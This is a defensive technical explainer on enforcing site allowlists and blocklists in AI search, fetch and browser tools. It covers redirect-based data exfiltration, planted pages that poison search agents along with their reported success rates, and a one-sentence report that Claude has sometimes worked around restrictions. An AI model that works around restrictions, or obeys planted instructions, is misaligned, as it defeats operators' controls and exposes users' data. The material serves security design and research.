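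It is also unclear whether the leaks had stopped. If "the same workflow" meant all 213 cases, two or three runs without a leak would be very unlikely by chance, and the problem had probably gone away. If it meant single requests, a 6.1% leak rate would still produce three requests in a row without a leak 83% of the time.

The filter's success rate also depends on how often blocked sites would have appeared without it, which nobody reported. If they would have appeared in all 213 cases, the filter removed them 94% of the time, but if they would have appeared in only 26, it removed them half the time. To find out, the developer would have needed to run the same requests without the blocklist.

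The report doesn't show how often OpenAI's blocklist fails in general. It covers one model, one kind of question and one undisclosed set of domains, so even a carefully measured rate would apply only to those. People are also more likely to post about a filter that fails than about one that works. The report includes no test of allowlists, but it does give operators a good reason to check for leaks.

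### Earlier complaints and a small test

Perplexity's users reported similar trouble earlier. In January 2025, a developer restricted a request to tfrbot.com, the site of a news feed bot, and asked what the bot cost. The answer cited other domains. *Perplexity search domain filter not working* reports that Perplexity ignored both a restriction to Yahoo News and an exclusion of YouTube. A reply suggested that the account tier might be the cause, because Perplexity's documentation at the time described domain filtering as a beta feature for customers at a certain tier. If so, the service accepted the filter from everyone else without applying it.

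TAhern-215, in *[Bug] search_domain_filter Ignored, Returns Hallucinated/Broken Links*, asked for results from cnn.com and received broken links to the Washington Post and the New York Times that appeared to be invented. If the model made them up while writing its answer, even a perfect search filter would not have stopped them, because they never passed through it.

These reports are old. The Perplexity code repository that contains the cnn.com complaint closed to new posts in July 2025, and the service may have changed a lot since then.

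*Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* describes a more methodical test of OpenAI's tool from March 2026, with six runs using two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and two versions of the search tool. An allowlist worked in only one request, which returned two sources, both from apnews.com, while every unfiltered search in the test listed 12. The drop from 12 to 2 could mean that the tool filters results after ranking them, but one request is far too little evidence to establish this.

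The allowlist worked only on the preview tool, although OpenAI documented the opposite. When the tester switched to the current tool, OpenAI rejected the filter as an unsupported parameter. The blocklist never worked. *Friction*, the tester's notes on the method, lists the three names tried for the setting: `exclude_domains`, `excluded_domains` and `blocked_domains`. All three produced errors, though OpenAI now documents the last one.

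OpenAI refused these requests outright, so nothing leaked and an operator would have noticed the failures at once. The test is weak evidence about the filter in its current form, but it shows that basic support was recently missing or broken.

The public evidence on enforcement seems to consist mostly of scattered reports like these, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an error rate in its documentation. An operator can estimate the rate by running varied requests with the filter on. If 300 requests return no outside address, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is about 1%. The requests should include questions that would normally bring up outside sites, which the operator can confirm by running them once without the filter. The result applies only until the vendor changes its search system, so the test is worth repeating.

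### Auditing a run

An answer's citations are the easiest record to check, but they are incomplete. OpenAI describes inline citations as only the most relevant references, so an answer could draw on a blocked forum, cite only the CDC and still pass a citation check.

OpenAI's `sources` field lists every consulted address, but the response omits it unless the developer adds `web_search_call.action.sources` to the request's `include` setting. The older Chat Completions interface doesn't offer complete source lists. An auditor should also save the record of pages the model opened.

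A script can then compare each address with the allowlist, using the filter's own matching rule. Some entries that fail will not be websites, because OpenAI lists live data feeds from other companies alongside the web addresses, labelled `oai-sports`, `oai-weather` and `oai-finance`. These feeds have no domain to match, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the site filter applies to them. A bank with an allowlist of regulators' sites, for example, might well find `oai-finance` in its logs. The script should report feeds separately so that the bank can decide whether they are acceptable.

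Keeping the search queries is also useful, because they can explain an empty list. In the March 2026 test, GPT-4o added "2023" to queries about current events. When only a few sites are permitted, an outdated year could easily exclude the page the user needs, and the operator might blame the filter.

Anthropic returns each search result with its address, title and date but encrypts the content, so an auditor can see which pages the tool found but not the full text the model received. Citations contain up to 150 characters of the cited passage.

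Newer versions of Anthropic's tool also include dynamic filtering, in which Claude writes and runs code to remove irrelevant material from the results before the rest enters the model's context. This is separate from the site filter, but it means that the log may include pages whose text the model never read. If the log contains an address outside the allowed sites, the site filter let something through, but that page may not have affected the answer.

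A developer can also remove search results from the log. If `response_inclusion` is set to `"excluded"`, Anthropic drops the results from the response once the model's code has finished with them. This suits applications that don't need the raw results, and it doesn't change what the model reads. But an auditor can't tell from such a response whether the search returned outside addresses, because the permitted ones are missing too. The clinic should keep the default, `"full"`.

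Asking the model which sites it used is no substitute for these records. The March 2026 tester also tried this, and *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* describes an answer with a stated count of 12 distinct sources but only one citation. The tester counted this as an overstatement, but the model may have read 12 pages and cited one. That part of the test used an interface with no source list, so the tester couldn't check.

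## Opening pages, following links and redirects

Search results contain only extracts, so the clinic's assistant has to open a page to read a whole drug label or trial report. The server may return the page or a redirect, which is a reply that gives another address to request instead. An allowlist that works during the search can still fail here, because the text may come from a different site than the one the model picked.

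### One page from search result to model

Suppose the assistant finds a PubMed abstract about semaglutide and hair loss and wants the full paper. PubMed often links to papers through doi.org, a service that gives each paper a permanent address and redirects readers to the publisher's current page for it. The clinic has added `doi.org` to its allowlist so that these links work.

The model passes the doi.org link from the abstract to the fetch tool. The tool finds doi.org on the allowlist and sends the request. The server replies with a redirect status code, such as 302, and a `Location` header containing an address on the publisher's site. The tool hasn't received any of the paper yet, and it has to decide whether to send a second request to the publisher's host, which isn't on the clinic's list.

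Many programming libraries follow redirects automatically. If a tool checks the list only once, before passing the address to such a library, it doesn't check the hosts that the redirects lead to. The library requests the publisher's page, perhaps follows another redirect or two through a login page, and returns whatever text it receives, which the tool gives to the model. The `doi.org` entry therefore allows access to every site that a DOI can point to. If the tool checks each new host, the entry is useful only if the clinic lists the publishers too.

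A safe tool turns off automatic redirects and handles each one itself:

1. Make the requested address the current address and start an empty record.
2. Parse the current address. Refuse it if the scheme isn't `https` or the host doesn't match the allowlist.
3. Look up the numeric network address behind the host name. Refuse it if it belongs to a private network.
4. Add the current address to the record and send the request to the numeric address from step 3.
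5. If the reply is a redirect, make its target the current address and return to step 2. Give up after a fixed number of redirects, such as five.
6. Otherwise, return the text together with the final address and the full record.

Step 3 exists because whoever controls a domain can point it at any machine, including one inside the clinic's own network. Anthropic's web fetch tool blocks private addresses. The list of allowed network hosts for its desktop app matches only names, not the IP addresses they point to.

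The check and the request must also interpret the address in the same way. The Unicode mismatch that Anthropic warns about can prevent this, which is another reason to use plain ASCII domain names.

The final address in step 6 matters for auditing. If the log contains only the doi.org address, a script that compares logged addresses with the allowlist will pass a paper from any publisher.

### What a single check misses

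Let $u_0$ be the address the model requests, $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ the addresses it is redirected to, $h(u)$ the host of an address, and $A$ the set of permitted hosts. The text comes from a permitted host if

$$h(u_n) \in A$$

but the tool contacts only permitted hosts if

$$h(u_i) \in A \ \text{ for every } i = 0, \ldots, n$$

When an allowed address redirects to a domain outside the allowlist, checking only the first address neither prevents requests to that domain nor keeps its text from the model. Checking the final address after the page has loaded can keep the text from the model, but the requests have already been sent.

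| When the tool checks | Can an outside server receive a request? | Can outside text reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| First address only | Yes | Yes |
| Final address only, after loading | Yes | No |
| First and final addresses, after loading | Yes | No |
| Every address, before each request | No | No |

Under the third row, a request can still reach an outside service. A permitted site can redirect through a service that counts clicks and then back to a permitted page, so the first and last addresses both pass. This might not matter to an operator who cares only about reliable text, but it's a failure for a clinic worried about patient data, because a redirect can carry part of the original address.

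OpenAI gives redirects as one reason a list of trusted sites is not enough to keep an agent's data safe. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can sometimes route a request through a trusted site to their own server.

### Which vendors document redirects

OpenAI's explanation is about ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't mention redirects in its documentation for the search tool it sells to developers, so a developer can't tell whether the tool applies the site filter to the first address, the last one or all of them.

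Anthropic's documentation varies by product. For a version of Claude Desktop meant for organisations that reach Claude through another provider, Anthropic says the app checks every fetch against the list of permitted hosts before sending the request, "including redirect targets". This applies in Chat mode and in Cowork, the app's mode for longer tasks, and matches the last row of the table.

Anthropic describes domain matching in detail for the web fetch tool in its developer platform but doesn't mention redirects. Each result includes a `url` field, which Anthropic defines only as the address the tool fetched. That could be the `doi.org` address or the publisher's. The clinic can't tell from the documentation whether its `doi.org` entry would return a paper or an error, or whether its log would show where a paper came from.

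Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes a third approach, according to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), a developer's inspection of the product. Its fetch tool automatically follows redirects within the same host but only reports redirects to a different one. To open the new address, the model has to request it separately, which gives the software another chance to check it. The inspection dates from October 2025, so the behaviour may have changed.

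An organisation can also replace Claude Desktop's fetching with its own server, which then controls which hosts are contacted and which redirects are followed. The app's list does not limit these fetches, so the clinic would have to build the six-step procedure into its server. Claude Desktop still enforces a version of the last step. Anthropic says that if a permission rule blocks a named site or requires approval for it, every fetch fails unless the server returns the page's final address.

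If the documentation doesn't explain how a tool handles redirects, an operator can test it with two websites the operator controls. The operator puts only the first on the allowlist, redirects a page there to the second, and asks the model to open that page. If the second site's log shows no request, the tool probably stopped at the redirect. If the log shows a request but the model receives an error, the tool checked the allowlist only after contacting the second site. If the model can quote the second page, the tool didn't enforce the allowlist on the redirect. Each run needs a new address because the tool might otherwise return a stored copy.

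### Addresses already in the conversation

Even without an allowlist, Anthropic's web fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. These can come from the user's messages, the results of tools that the operator's own software runs, or earlier searches and fetches. The tool won't open addresses that Claude makes up or that come from the containers where Claude runs code.

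The fetch tool opens only exact addresses that have appeared before, which blocks the simplest way to steal data through a web address. If a planted instruction makes the model write a new address containing a patient's name, the tool won't open it. The rule also stops the tool from trying an address the model has misremembered, though the model could still print a broken link in its answer.

The rule is not an allowlist, because every page the model opens can supply new addresses. Let $C_t$ be the addresses in the conversation after turn $t$, and let $L(o_t)$ be those in the page or results that arrive on the next turn. Then

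$$C_{t+1} = C_t \cup L(o_{t+1})$$

writing $o_{t+1}$ for that new material. The set of acceptable addresses grows as the model reads, while an allowlist stays fixed. If the clinic relied on the address rule alone, a CDC page could link to a university, whose page could link to a patients' forum. The model could open all three without inventing anything. With an allowlist as well, an address has to pass both tests, so the model could read the CDC page but not the other two.

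Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, points out that the addresses in a user's message don't always come from the user. Many applications paste in other material, and the results of an operator's own tools can also contain untrusted text. If the clinic's software pasted in an email for the assistant to summarise, a link in the email would count as an address from the user. Willison considers the ban on invented addresses the most protective part of the rule. He considers an allowlist much stronger, provided that none of the permitted sites can pass data to an outsider, which he notes is hard to guarantee. Anthropic gives an example involving the shell, the command line that an agent can use to run programs. Many organisations send requests to a cloud provider through the same host, so a shell command could send data to an outsider's account on a permitted host.

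The model's choice of link can reveal information. If a page offers $n$ links and the model opens one, the owner of the linked sites learns at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or 4 bits for 16 links. This is far less than a patient record, but it adds up over repeated fetches, which is a reason to use the cap on fetches that Anthropic recommends.

The error codes help an operator see which rule stopped a fetch. A later version of Anthropic's documentation lists `url_not_in_prior_context` for an address that has not appeared in the conversation. Another code, `url_not_allowed`, covers the operator's domain lists, organisation settings, private addresses and robots.txt. The clinic can therefore tell an invented address from a blocked site, but it can't tell from the code alone whether its own list or the site's owner caused the block.

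OpenAI uses a different test in ChatGPT. Before an agent automatically opens an address, OpenAI checks whether a crawler with no access to users' conversations has already seen that exact address on the public web. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site or asks the user to confirm. An address containing a patient's name would probably fail, even if it came from an email the user had pasted into the conversation. An attacker's ordinary public web page could pass, because the check covers only what the address might reveal. OpenAI states that the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

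OpenAI chose this test partly because strict site lists cause frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them. That is a good reason for a general assistant not to depend on an allowlist. The clinic has less reason to worry about such warnings, since its software can refuse an outside page without asking anyone, but its assistant then can't read useful pages outside the list.

### Searching stored pages only

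An operator can avoid live redirects by keeping the assistant off the live web. In OpenAI's current search tool for developers, setting `external_web_access` to `false` limits the search to cached or indexed content.

While the assistant answers a patient's question from stored pages, the site's server should receive no request, so it can't redirect the assistant or log details in a web address. This protects against leaks to websites, but the search query still goes to OpenAI.

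The setting does not restrict sites, so the clinic still needs its allowlist to exclude stored forum posts. It also does not undo a redirect that OpenAI's crawler followed when it collected the page. If the crawler started at doi.org and stored a publisher's text, the filter might compare either address with the list, because OpenAI doesn't specify which one it keeps. The stored copy would also include any instructions planted in the page before the crawler's visit.

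Stored pages can also be out of date. If the FDA changes a warning on a drug label, the assistant may keep reading the old version until OpenAI updates its copy. The clinic doesn't control when that happens, and OpenAI's documentation of the setting describes no way to hold the collection constant by choosing a snapshot from a particular date.

Anthropic's web fetch tool also keeps copies of pages, mainly for speed. In newer versions, a developer can set `use_cache` to `false` to get fresh content, but Anthropic describes no setting that limits the tool to stored pages and prevents live requests. The clinic would want to bypass the cache for a recently changed drug label, but it can't do that and also avoid contacting outside servers.

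### One product, several lists

A restriction on opening pages may not apply to the assistant's other routes to the web. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, the list of allowed network hosts in its desktop app does not apply to web search, the app's own connections, or connectors, which link the assistant to other services such as document stores or databases.

Suppose the clinic uses Claude Desktop through another provider, enters its five sites in this list and configures nothing else. A patient asks about semaglutide and hair loss.

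| Channel | What the assistant might do | Does the network host list apply? | Where the clinic has to set a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Find a forum post about hair loss | No | With the search provider |
| Web fetch in Chat or Cowork | Open the post | Yes, so the app refuses | In this list |
| Shell command in Cowork's sandbox | Download the post with a script | Yes | In this list and in plugin settings |
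| Connector | Get an article from a literature service | No | In the connector's settings |
| Browser extension | Open the post in Chrome | The extension has separate settings | In the extension's settings |

The forum's text can reach the answer even though the app refuses to open the page, because the search result includes an extract. Someone who checked only the fetch log might conclude that the answer didn't use the forum. A connector to a literature service could likewise return an article from a publisher outside the five sites.

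The clinic can close the search gap by running its own search server and limiting it to the clinic's five sites. It would then no longer depend on the search provider to apply the filter. Claude Desktop sends this server the search terms and accepts a list of titles, addresses and extracts in return. Anthropic uses at most 10 results and cuts each extract to 600 characters. Connectors would still need separate controls.

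Shell commands run in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. But according to Anthropic, a plugin that adds a command-line tool to Cowork can allow access to hosts that are not on the list, so the clinic would have to review its plugins too.

The same list works differently in Code sessions, where Claude writes and runs software. There, Claude may fetch from listed hosts without asking, and Anthropic states that the list doesn't block fetches from other hosts. New Code sessions start in a mode that doesn't ask the user before fetching from an unlisted host, so the clinic's five entries would look like a restriction but leave the rest of the web open. An administrator can require approval for every fetch or remove the fetch tool.

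Entry syntax also differs between lists. Anthropic's developer tools reject `*.fda.gov`, but Anthropic tells administrators to enter both `fda.gov` and `*.fda.gov` in the network host list, because `fda.gov` alone doesn't cover subdomains there. If the clinic copied only `fda.gov` from the developer tools' list to the host list, the assistant could find a drug label at `www.accessdata.fda.gov` but not open it. Path entries cause a similar mismatch between Anthropic's search and fetch filters.

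### A shared list and its limits

Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic product that runs agents in cloud sandboxes, can apply one list to both the code in the sandbox and the web search and fetch tools. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, this list is called `allowed_hosts` and applies in the "limited" networking mode. If it is empty, neither web tool returns anything. The "unrestricted" mode doesn't limit the web tools, so an operator who chooses it needs a separate filter for them.

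A drawback of sharing a list is that any site the clinic opens for reading is also open to the agent's code, which can send data as well as receive it. Two further switches let the code reach connected services and public sources of software packages, including GitHub, but neither adds hosts for search or fetch. With the package switch on, the fetch tool still couldn't open a GitHub page that isn't on the clinic's list, but a script in the sandbox could download material from GitHub and print it for the model.

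According to the same documentation, Anthropic's service omits results from hosts outside `allowed_hosts`, while adding the sites to the search tool's own `allowed_domains` list "makes it search those sites". This suggests that the host list removes results after the search, while the domain list controls which sites are searched. If so, a clinic that filled in only the host list could get few or no results even when its five sites had relevant pages. Filling in both lists should give better coverage.

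*Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a set of undated personal notes, records the opposite rule for this product, which is that the networking settings don't constrain the web tools. The notes may describe an earlier version. An operator who followed them now could choose limited networking, leave the host list empty and get no results from any search.

Other companies separate these controls too. Cassidy, which sells a platform for workplace agents, lets administrators turn off internet access for code execution without affecting web search, web fetch or connectors. Posit's chatlas library lets a developer pass an allowlist to Claude's fetch tool, but for OpenAI models Posit recommends a separate fetch server. A filter on OpenAI's search tool wouldn't cover that server, so the developer would need to restrict the server directly.

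Gaps like these matter more when a model keeps looking for a way to finish its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude has sometimes worked around restrictions. Telling a model to use only the five sites therefore doesn't replace closing the other channels. In its advice on cloud sandboxes, Anthropic warns that "Model behavior is not a security control" and recommends network settings and permission policies.

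### Site limits in browser agents

A browser agent uses a web browser as a person would, clicking links and filling in forms. It is harder to restrict than a fetch tool, which may need only one document. A browser also loads a page's images, fonts and scripts, often from other hosts, and a script can send the browser to a new address without a redirect from the server. If a filter checks only the URL in the address bar, the browser can still contact sites outside the allowlist.

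When a user previews a web page in a Code session, Claude Desktop lets the page load content only from the user's own device and the hosts on a saved network list. Anthropic notes that this limit doesn't apply if the list is unset or contains `*`. The clinic would also have to list any outside hosts that supply a page's scripts or fonts, and the agent's shell commands could then reach those hosts too.

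This protection covers the preview but not the user's ordinary browser, where a task started in the desktop app can continue through the Claude in Chrome extension. An owner can turn the extension off for everyone from its page in the organisation settings. If the clinic doesn't need the extension, turning it off is simpler than maintaining another set of limits.

OpenAI has extended Safe Url, its protection against data leaks, to its Atlas browser and to ChatGPT's deep research feature. It applies when Atlas opens a page, and when deep research opens a page or runs a search. If Safe Url detects that an action would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation or blocks the action. Safe Url can't replace the clinic's allowlist, because the assistant could still read an unreliable medical site if doing so sent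 nothing private.

The clinic could add a firewall or a proxy (a server that relays its computers' web traffic) and permit only approved hosts. This would cover browsers and scripts on its own machines, including requests that an app's settings had missed. But when search or fetch runs on a vendor's servers, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the vendor has to enforce the list, because the clinic's network carries only the conversation with the vendor.

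## Copies, syndicated articles and user posts on permitted sites

A site filter can work perfectly during search and fetching and still let in text that the operator wanted to keep out. The filter compares a page's address with a list, and the address identifies only the site that serves the page, not the person or organisation that wrote the text.

Suppose a patient writes on a forum that her hair stopped falling out when she halved her semaglutide dose. A news site quotes the post, and a web portal republishes the article. Researchers also include the post in a study of patients' experiences, and the study's abstract appears on PubMed. If the clinic blocked only the forum, its assistant could still read the claim on the other three sites. With the five-site allowlist, it could read the claim only on PubMed.

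More generally, let $H$ be the set of hosts that carry a text, whether in the original or in a copy. A blocklist $B$ has to cover every one of them to keep the text out, while an allowlist $A$ only has to include none of them:

$$H \subseteq B \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad H \cap A = \varnothing$$

Each new copy can add a host to $H$. A blocklist fails if even one copy is on a site it doesn't list, which is also a problem for testers because exam questions circulate on many sites. An allowlist fails only if a copy is on a permitted site.

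### How outside text gets onto a site

The table assumes that the filter itself makes no mistakes.

| Route | Does it defeat an allowlist? | Does it defeat a blocklist? | What a reader of the citations sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syndication, where a site republishes an article by agreement | Yes, if the republishing site is permitted | Yes, if only the original publisher is blocked | The republisher's address |
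| Mirrors and unofficial copies | Rarely, because few trusted sites host them | Yes, until someone lists each mirror | An address the reader may not recognise |
| Quotation | Yes, for the quoted passage | Yes, for the quoted passage | The page that quotes it |
| Encyclopedia summaries | Yes, if the encyclopedia is permitted | Yes, in paraphrase | The encyclopedia article, but not its footnotes |
| Repositories of papers or code | Yes, if the repository is permitted | Yes, if the author also deposits the work there | The repository's address, whoever wrote the work |
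| Comments | Yes, if the page above them is permitted | Yes, if a commenter repeats blocked material | The address of the page above them |
| Hosted user pages | Yes, if the entry covers the whole platform | Yes, if the user also posts elsewhere | The platform's address, sometimes with a username |
| Machine-written summaries | Yes, if a permitted site publishes them | Yes | The summary's address, often with no named source |

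The clinic's five sites belong to public institutions, but outsiders write much of the content on them. Drug companies draft the labels that the FDA approves, and trial sponsors submit their own records to ClinicalTrials.gov. An answer about semaglutide's side effects might cite two US government sites for text that the drug's manufacturer wrote.

That text may well be accurate, and the FDA reviews labels closely, but the reader might mistake it for an independent assessment. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) illustrates this distinction with a product recommendation based on a paid affiliate's review. The review can support every word of the recommendation, so a citation check would pass, but the reader still wouldn't know that someone paid for the review.

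Hosted user pages are riskier because nobody has to approve them. An entry for `github.com` admits files from anyone with a GitHub account, and under the right-to-left matching rule an entry for `google.com` also admits `sites.google.com`, where anyone can build a website. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT that came from an unreliable GitHub page and exposed his private key. GitHub is a natural entry on a coding assistant's allowlist, and that entry would have admitted the page.

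### Audits of AI citations

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well eight AI search tools credit their sources and published the results in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article, making 1,600 queries in all. Each query asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results.

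The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Some recognised the article but linked to a copy. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of three of the ten Tribune articles, and the free version cited an unofficial copy of another. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a USA Today article that Yahoo News had republished. A blocklist containing `usatoday.com` would not have blocked that copy either.

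Perplexity Pro also correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked its crawler. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although National Geographic had also blocked the crawler. The researchers thought Perplexity might have disregarded National Geographic's robots.txt file, but they acknowledged that a chatbot could also learn about restricted articles from other sites that mention them. Outside observers can't easily tell which of these happened.

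The Tow Center gives examples of copies but no overall rate. It ran each query once, could not see whether publishers used blocking tools other than robots.txt, and tested a task that few ordinary users would set. The search tools have also changed a lot since the test.

Syndicated pieces made up 6.2% of news citations and 0.9% of all citations in the data for BuzzStream's *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations [New Data]*. BuzzStream, which sells software for digital publicity, looked for well-known syndication networks, such as MSN and Yahoo, and checked authors' names, so it probably missed many unofficial copies.

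Copying matters more when someone does it on purpose. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, studied a Chinese network that publishes paid promotional articles in the hope that AI assistants will repeat them. The network posts on three platforms that accept articles from the public: Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. The researchers put buyers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and collected 1,580 distinct cited pages that they could retrieve. They then traced these pages back to the network using three definitions:

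| What counts as a network page | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|
| A network account wrote it on one of the three platforms | 4.5% |
| The above, or its title or byline matches the network's | 7.2% |
| The above, or it names the client that the question was about | 20% |

The last figure is an upper bound, because it includes genuine coverage of the clients. The other two suggest that blocking all three platforms would have removed the 4.5% but missed the remaining 2.7 percentage points, most of which are probably copies on other sites. Baidu's assistant reached the network mainly through Baijiahao, which Baidu owns. Most of the other assistants reached it through copies on portals and aggregator pages, which republish or summarise material from elsewhere. Copies can also spread faster than anyone could update a list by hand. When the same two accounts repeatedly shared articles across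 platforms, the copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the original.

An allowlist would have stopped most of this unless it included a large portal. One cited page on Sina Finance, a Chinese financial news site, promoted a brand of quercetin, a dietary supplement, and claimed it was 87% ahead in clearing the lungs. An operator who had allowed the site for market news would also have let in this dubious health claim.

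Machine-written pages seem easier to exclude with a short allowlist of prominent sites. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran an AI-text detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect, and it classified about 16% as machine-written. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the machine-written pages. The true share could be higher, since the detector missed about 31% of articles in a trial on sites known for publishing machine-written ones. A machine-written page can still be accurate. The top 25 domains also include Reddit and YouTube, so a widely cited site isn't necessarily a good allowlist entry.

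### Reddit's lawsuit over text in search results

The extracts in search results are also partial copies. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in New York, accuses three data firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, of taking Reddit text from Google's results pages. It alleges that they got around Google's system for keeping out automated visitors and accessed about three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

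Reddit also accuses Perplexity of using material taken this way. As evidence, it describes a test post that only Google's crawler could read. Perplexity allegedly reproduced the post's contents within hours.

The defendants dispute the claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), Perplexity argued in January 2026 that it couldn't be liable for merely buying scraped data, and complained of a "daisy chain" of steps between itself and the alleged wrongdoing. SerpApi (2026) argues in a press statement that people posted on Reddit publicly and freely, and that Reddit now wants to make money from their contributions.

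On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer declined to dismiss Reddit's main claims, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit can still argue that the defendants illegally bypassed an access control and conspired to do so. The judge dismissed its claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, and a claim about tools that enable copying. A ruling at this stage decides only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law.

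SerpApi denied the remaining claims on August 28 and filed antitrust counterclaims. According to *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026), SerpApi alleges that since July 2024 Reddit has given Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and given every other search engine one that forbids it. Google is suing SerpApi separately in California. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the court ruled against Google again in November 2026 but gave it 21 days to amend its complaint.

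If Reddit is right, refusing Perplexity's crawler did not keep Reddit's text out of Perplexity's search tool. An operator's blocklist might still work. Reddit complains that Perplexity's citations to it rose forty-fold, so at least some results must have carried Reddit addresses that a filter could match. The filter would fail if the tool stored the text under the address of the search engine's results page. For the same reason, the clinic shouldn't let its fetch tool open search engine results pages, which contain extracts from sites outside the allowlist.

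### Planted text in search results

Someone who wants to mislead a search agent can write a page for it to find. The attack works if the agent reads the page and then accepts it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{read})$$

A site filter can lower the first factor, but it does nothing about the second.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* describes experiments with two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers used 641 hard questions from the web-browsing test BrowseComp, with a local document collection in place of the live web. For each question, they took a wrong answer from another model and had gpt-oss-120b write a page supporting it.

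When the researchers inserted the page directly into the search results, the agents gave the planted answer about 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell from over 20% to nearly zero. They also made fewer searches and reported more confidence in their answers.

In a more realistic version, the researchers put the planted pages among more than 100,000 ordinary documents, and the agents had to find them. The larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time. The rate was 18.5% when each question had three planted pages that each supported only one fact from the question. An attacker could write such single-fact pages without knowing exactly what users will ask.

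If the larger model accepted a planted page equally often in both versions, it would have found one for about $0.229 / 0.80 \approx 29\%$ of the questions. That rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary medical questions on the open web. The retriever ranked documents by matching words, which favours a page written to fit the question. The questions were also so hard that the larger model answered only 21.9% correctly without any planted pages, so the false answer often had little competition.

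Dong and colleagues focused on the second factor and tested 17 models. They wrote 300 test cases in which a user asks a harmless question and one of the search results is unreliable. The unreliable page might contain misinformation, advertising, biased or harmful material, or instructions to the model. By default, they added it to five real Google results.

The attack succeeded 90.5% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini when the model received one set of search results. The rate fell to 57.4% when the same model worked as a deep research agent, which can search again and compare sources. The researchers describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a search tool as the safest combination, at 4.6%. Misinformation was the most effective type of attack on average. These rates cover only cases in which the page had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder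 to fool.

The researchers also tried two defences. Warning the model about unreliable websites did little. Using GPT-4.1-mini to screen the results roughly halved the success rate, though it caught only 44% of the bad pages. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Salesforce tested a site filter.

If the planted page is on an outside site and the allowlist filter works, the agent never reads the page and the attack fails. If the page is on a permitted site, the filter offers no protection and might help the attacker. Dong and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the search returned fewer results, since there was less genuine material to counter the planted page. An allowlist that cuts 20 results to two or three could have the same effect.

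The protection an allowlist gives depends on who can publish on the permitted sites. An attacker who wants to put text on the CDC's main pages has to deceive its staff or break into the site. Getting a false claim onto PubMed usually requires a journal to accept a paper, which is slow but possible. On Reddit or GitHub, anyone can post in a few minutes. An allowlist that includes either still limits where an attacker can publish, but the attacker needs only one site where anyone can post.

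### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a narrower entry. If a site publishes its own articles under `/news` and users' posts under `/forum`, an operator can permit only `/news`, provided the tool supports paths. Anthropic's search tool supports them, but its fetch tool doesn't. Platforms that give each user a subdomain are easier to handle, because an entry such as `writer.substack.com` admits one newsletter without the rest of Substack. Path entries don't help when a portal stores syndicated and original articles side by side. Even a reputable publisher's own section may contain advertising. Tang and colleagues found that 51 of the accounts matching the network's posting patterns belonged to genuine news outlets carrying sponsored content.

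An operator can also permit a whole site but block its user-content sections, if those sections have their own addresses. This requires a tool that accepts an allowlist and a blocklist together, which Anthropic's doesn't. Comments usually share their article's address, so blocking them by address would block the article too. If the clinic runs its own fetch server, it could remove the comments before the model reads the page, but it would need to do this separately for each site's layout.

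Another approach is to trace each claim to its original source, which models often don't name unless asked. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) found that 52% of AI answers about Canadian news linked to a Canadian page, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When asked for the outlet's name, the models gave one in 74% to 97% of answers. It is therefore worth instructing the assistant to name the original source, though the Tow Center's results are a reason to check the names. The allowlist can also prevent tracing. If a CDC page summarises a study from a journal's website that is not on the allowlist, the assistant can't open the study to check the summary. The clinic would have to add the journal or have a staff member follow the link.

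The remaining option is to compare the texts themselves. A common method breaks each text into every run of, say, five consecutive words. Let $S(o)$ be the set of runs in an original and $S(p)$ the set in a page that might copy it. The share of the original that reappears is

$$r = \frac{|S(o) \cap S(p)|}{|S(o)|}$$

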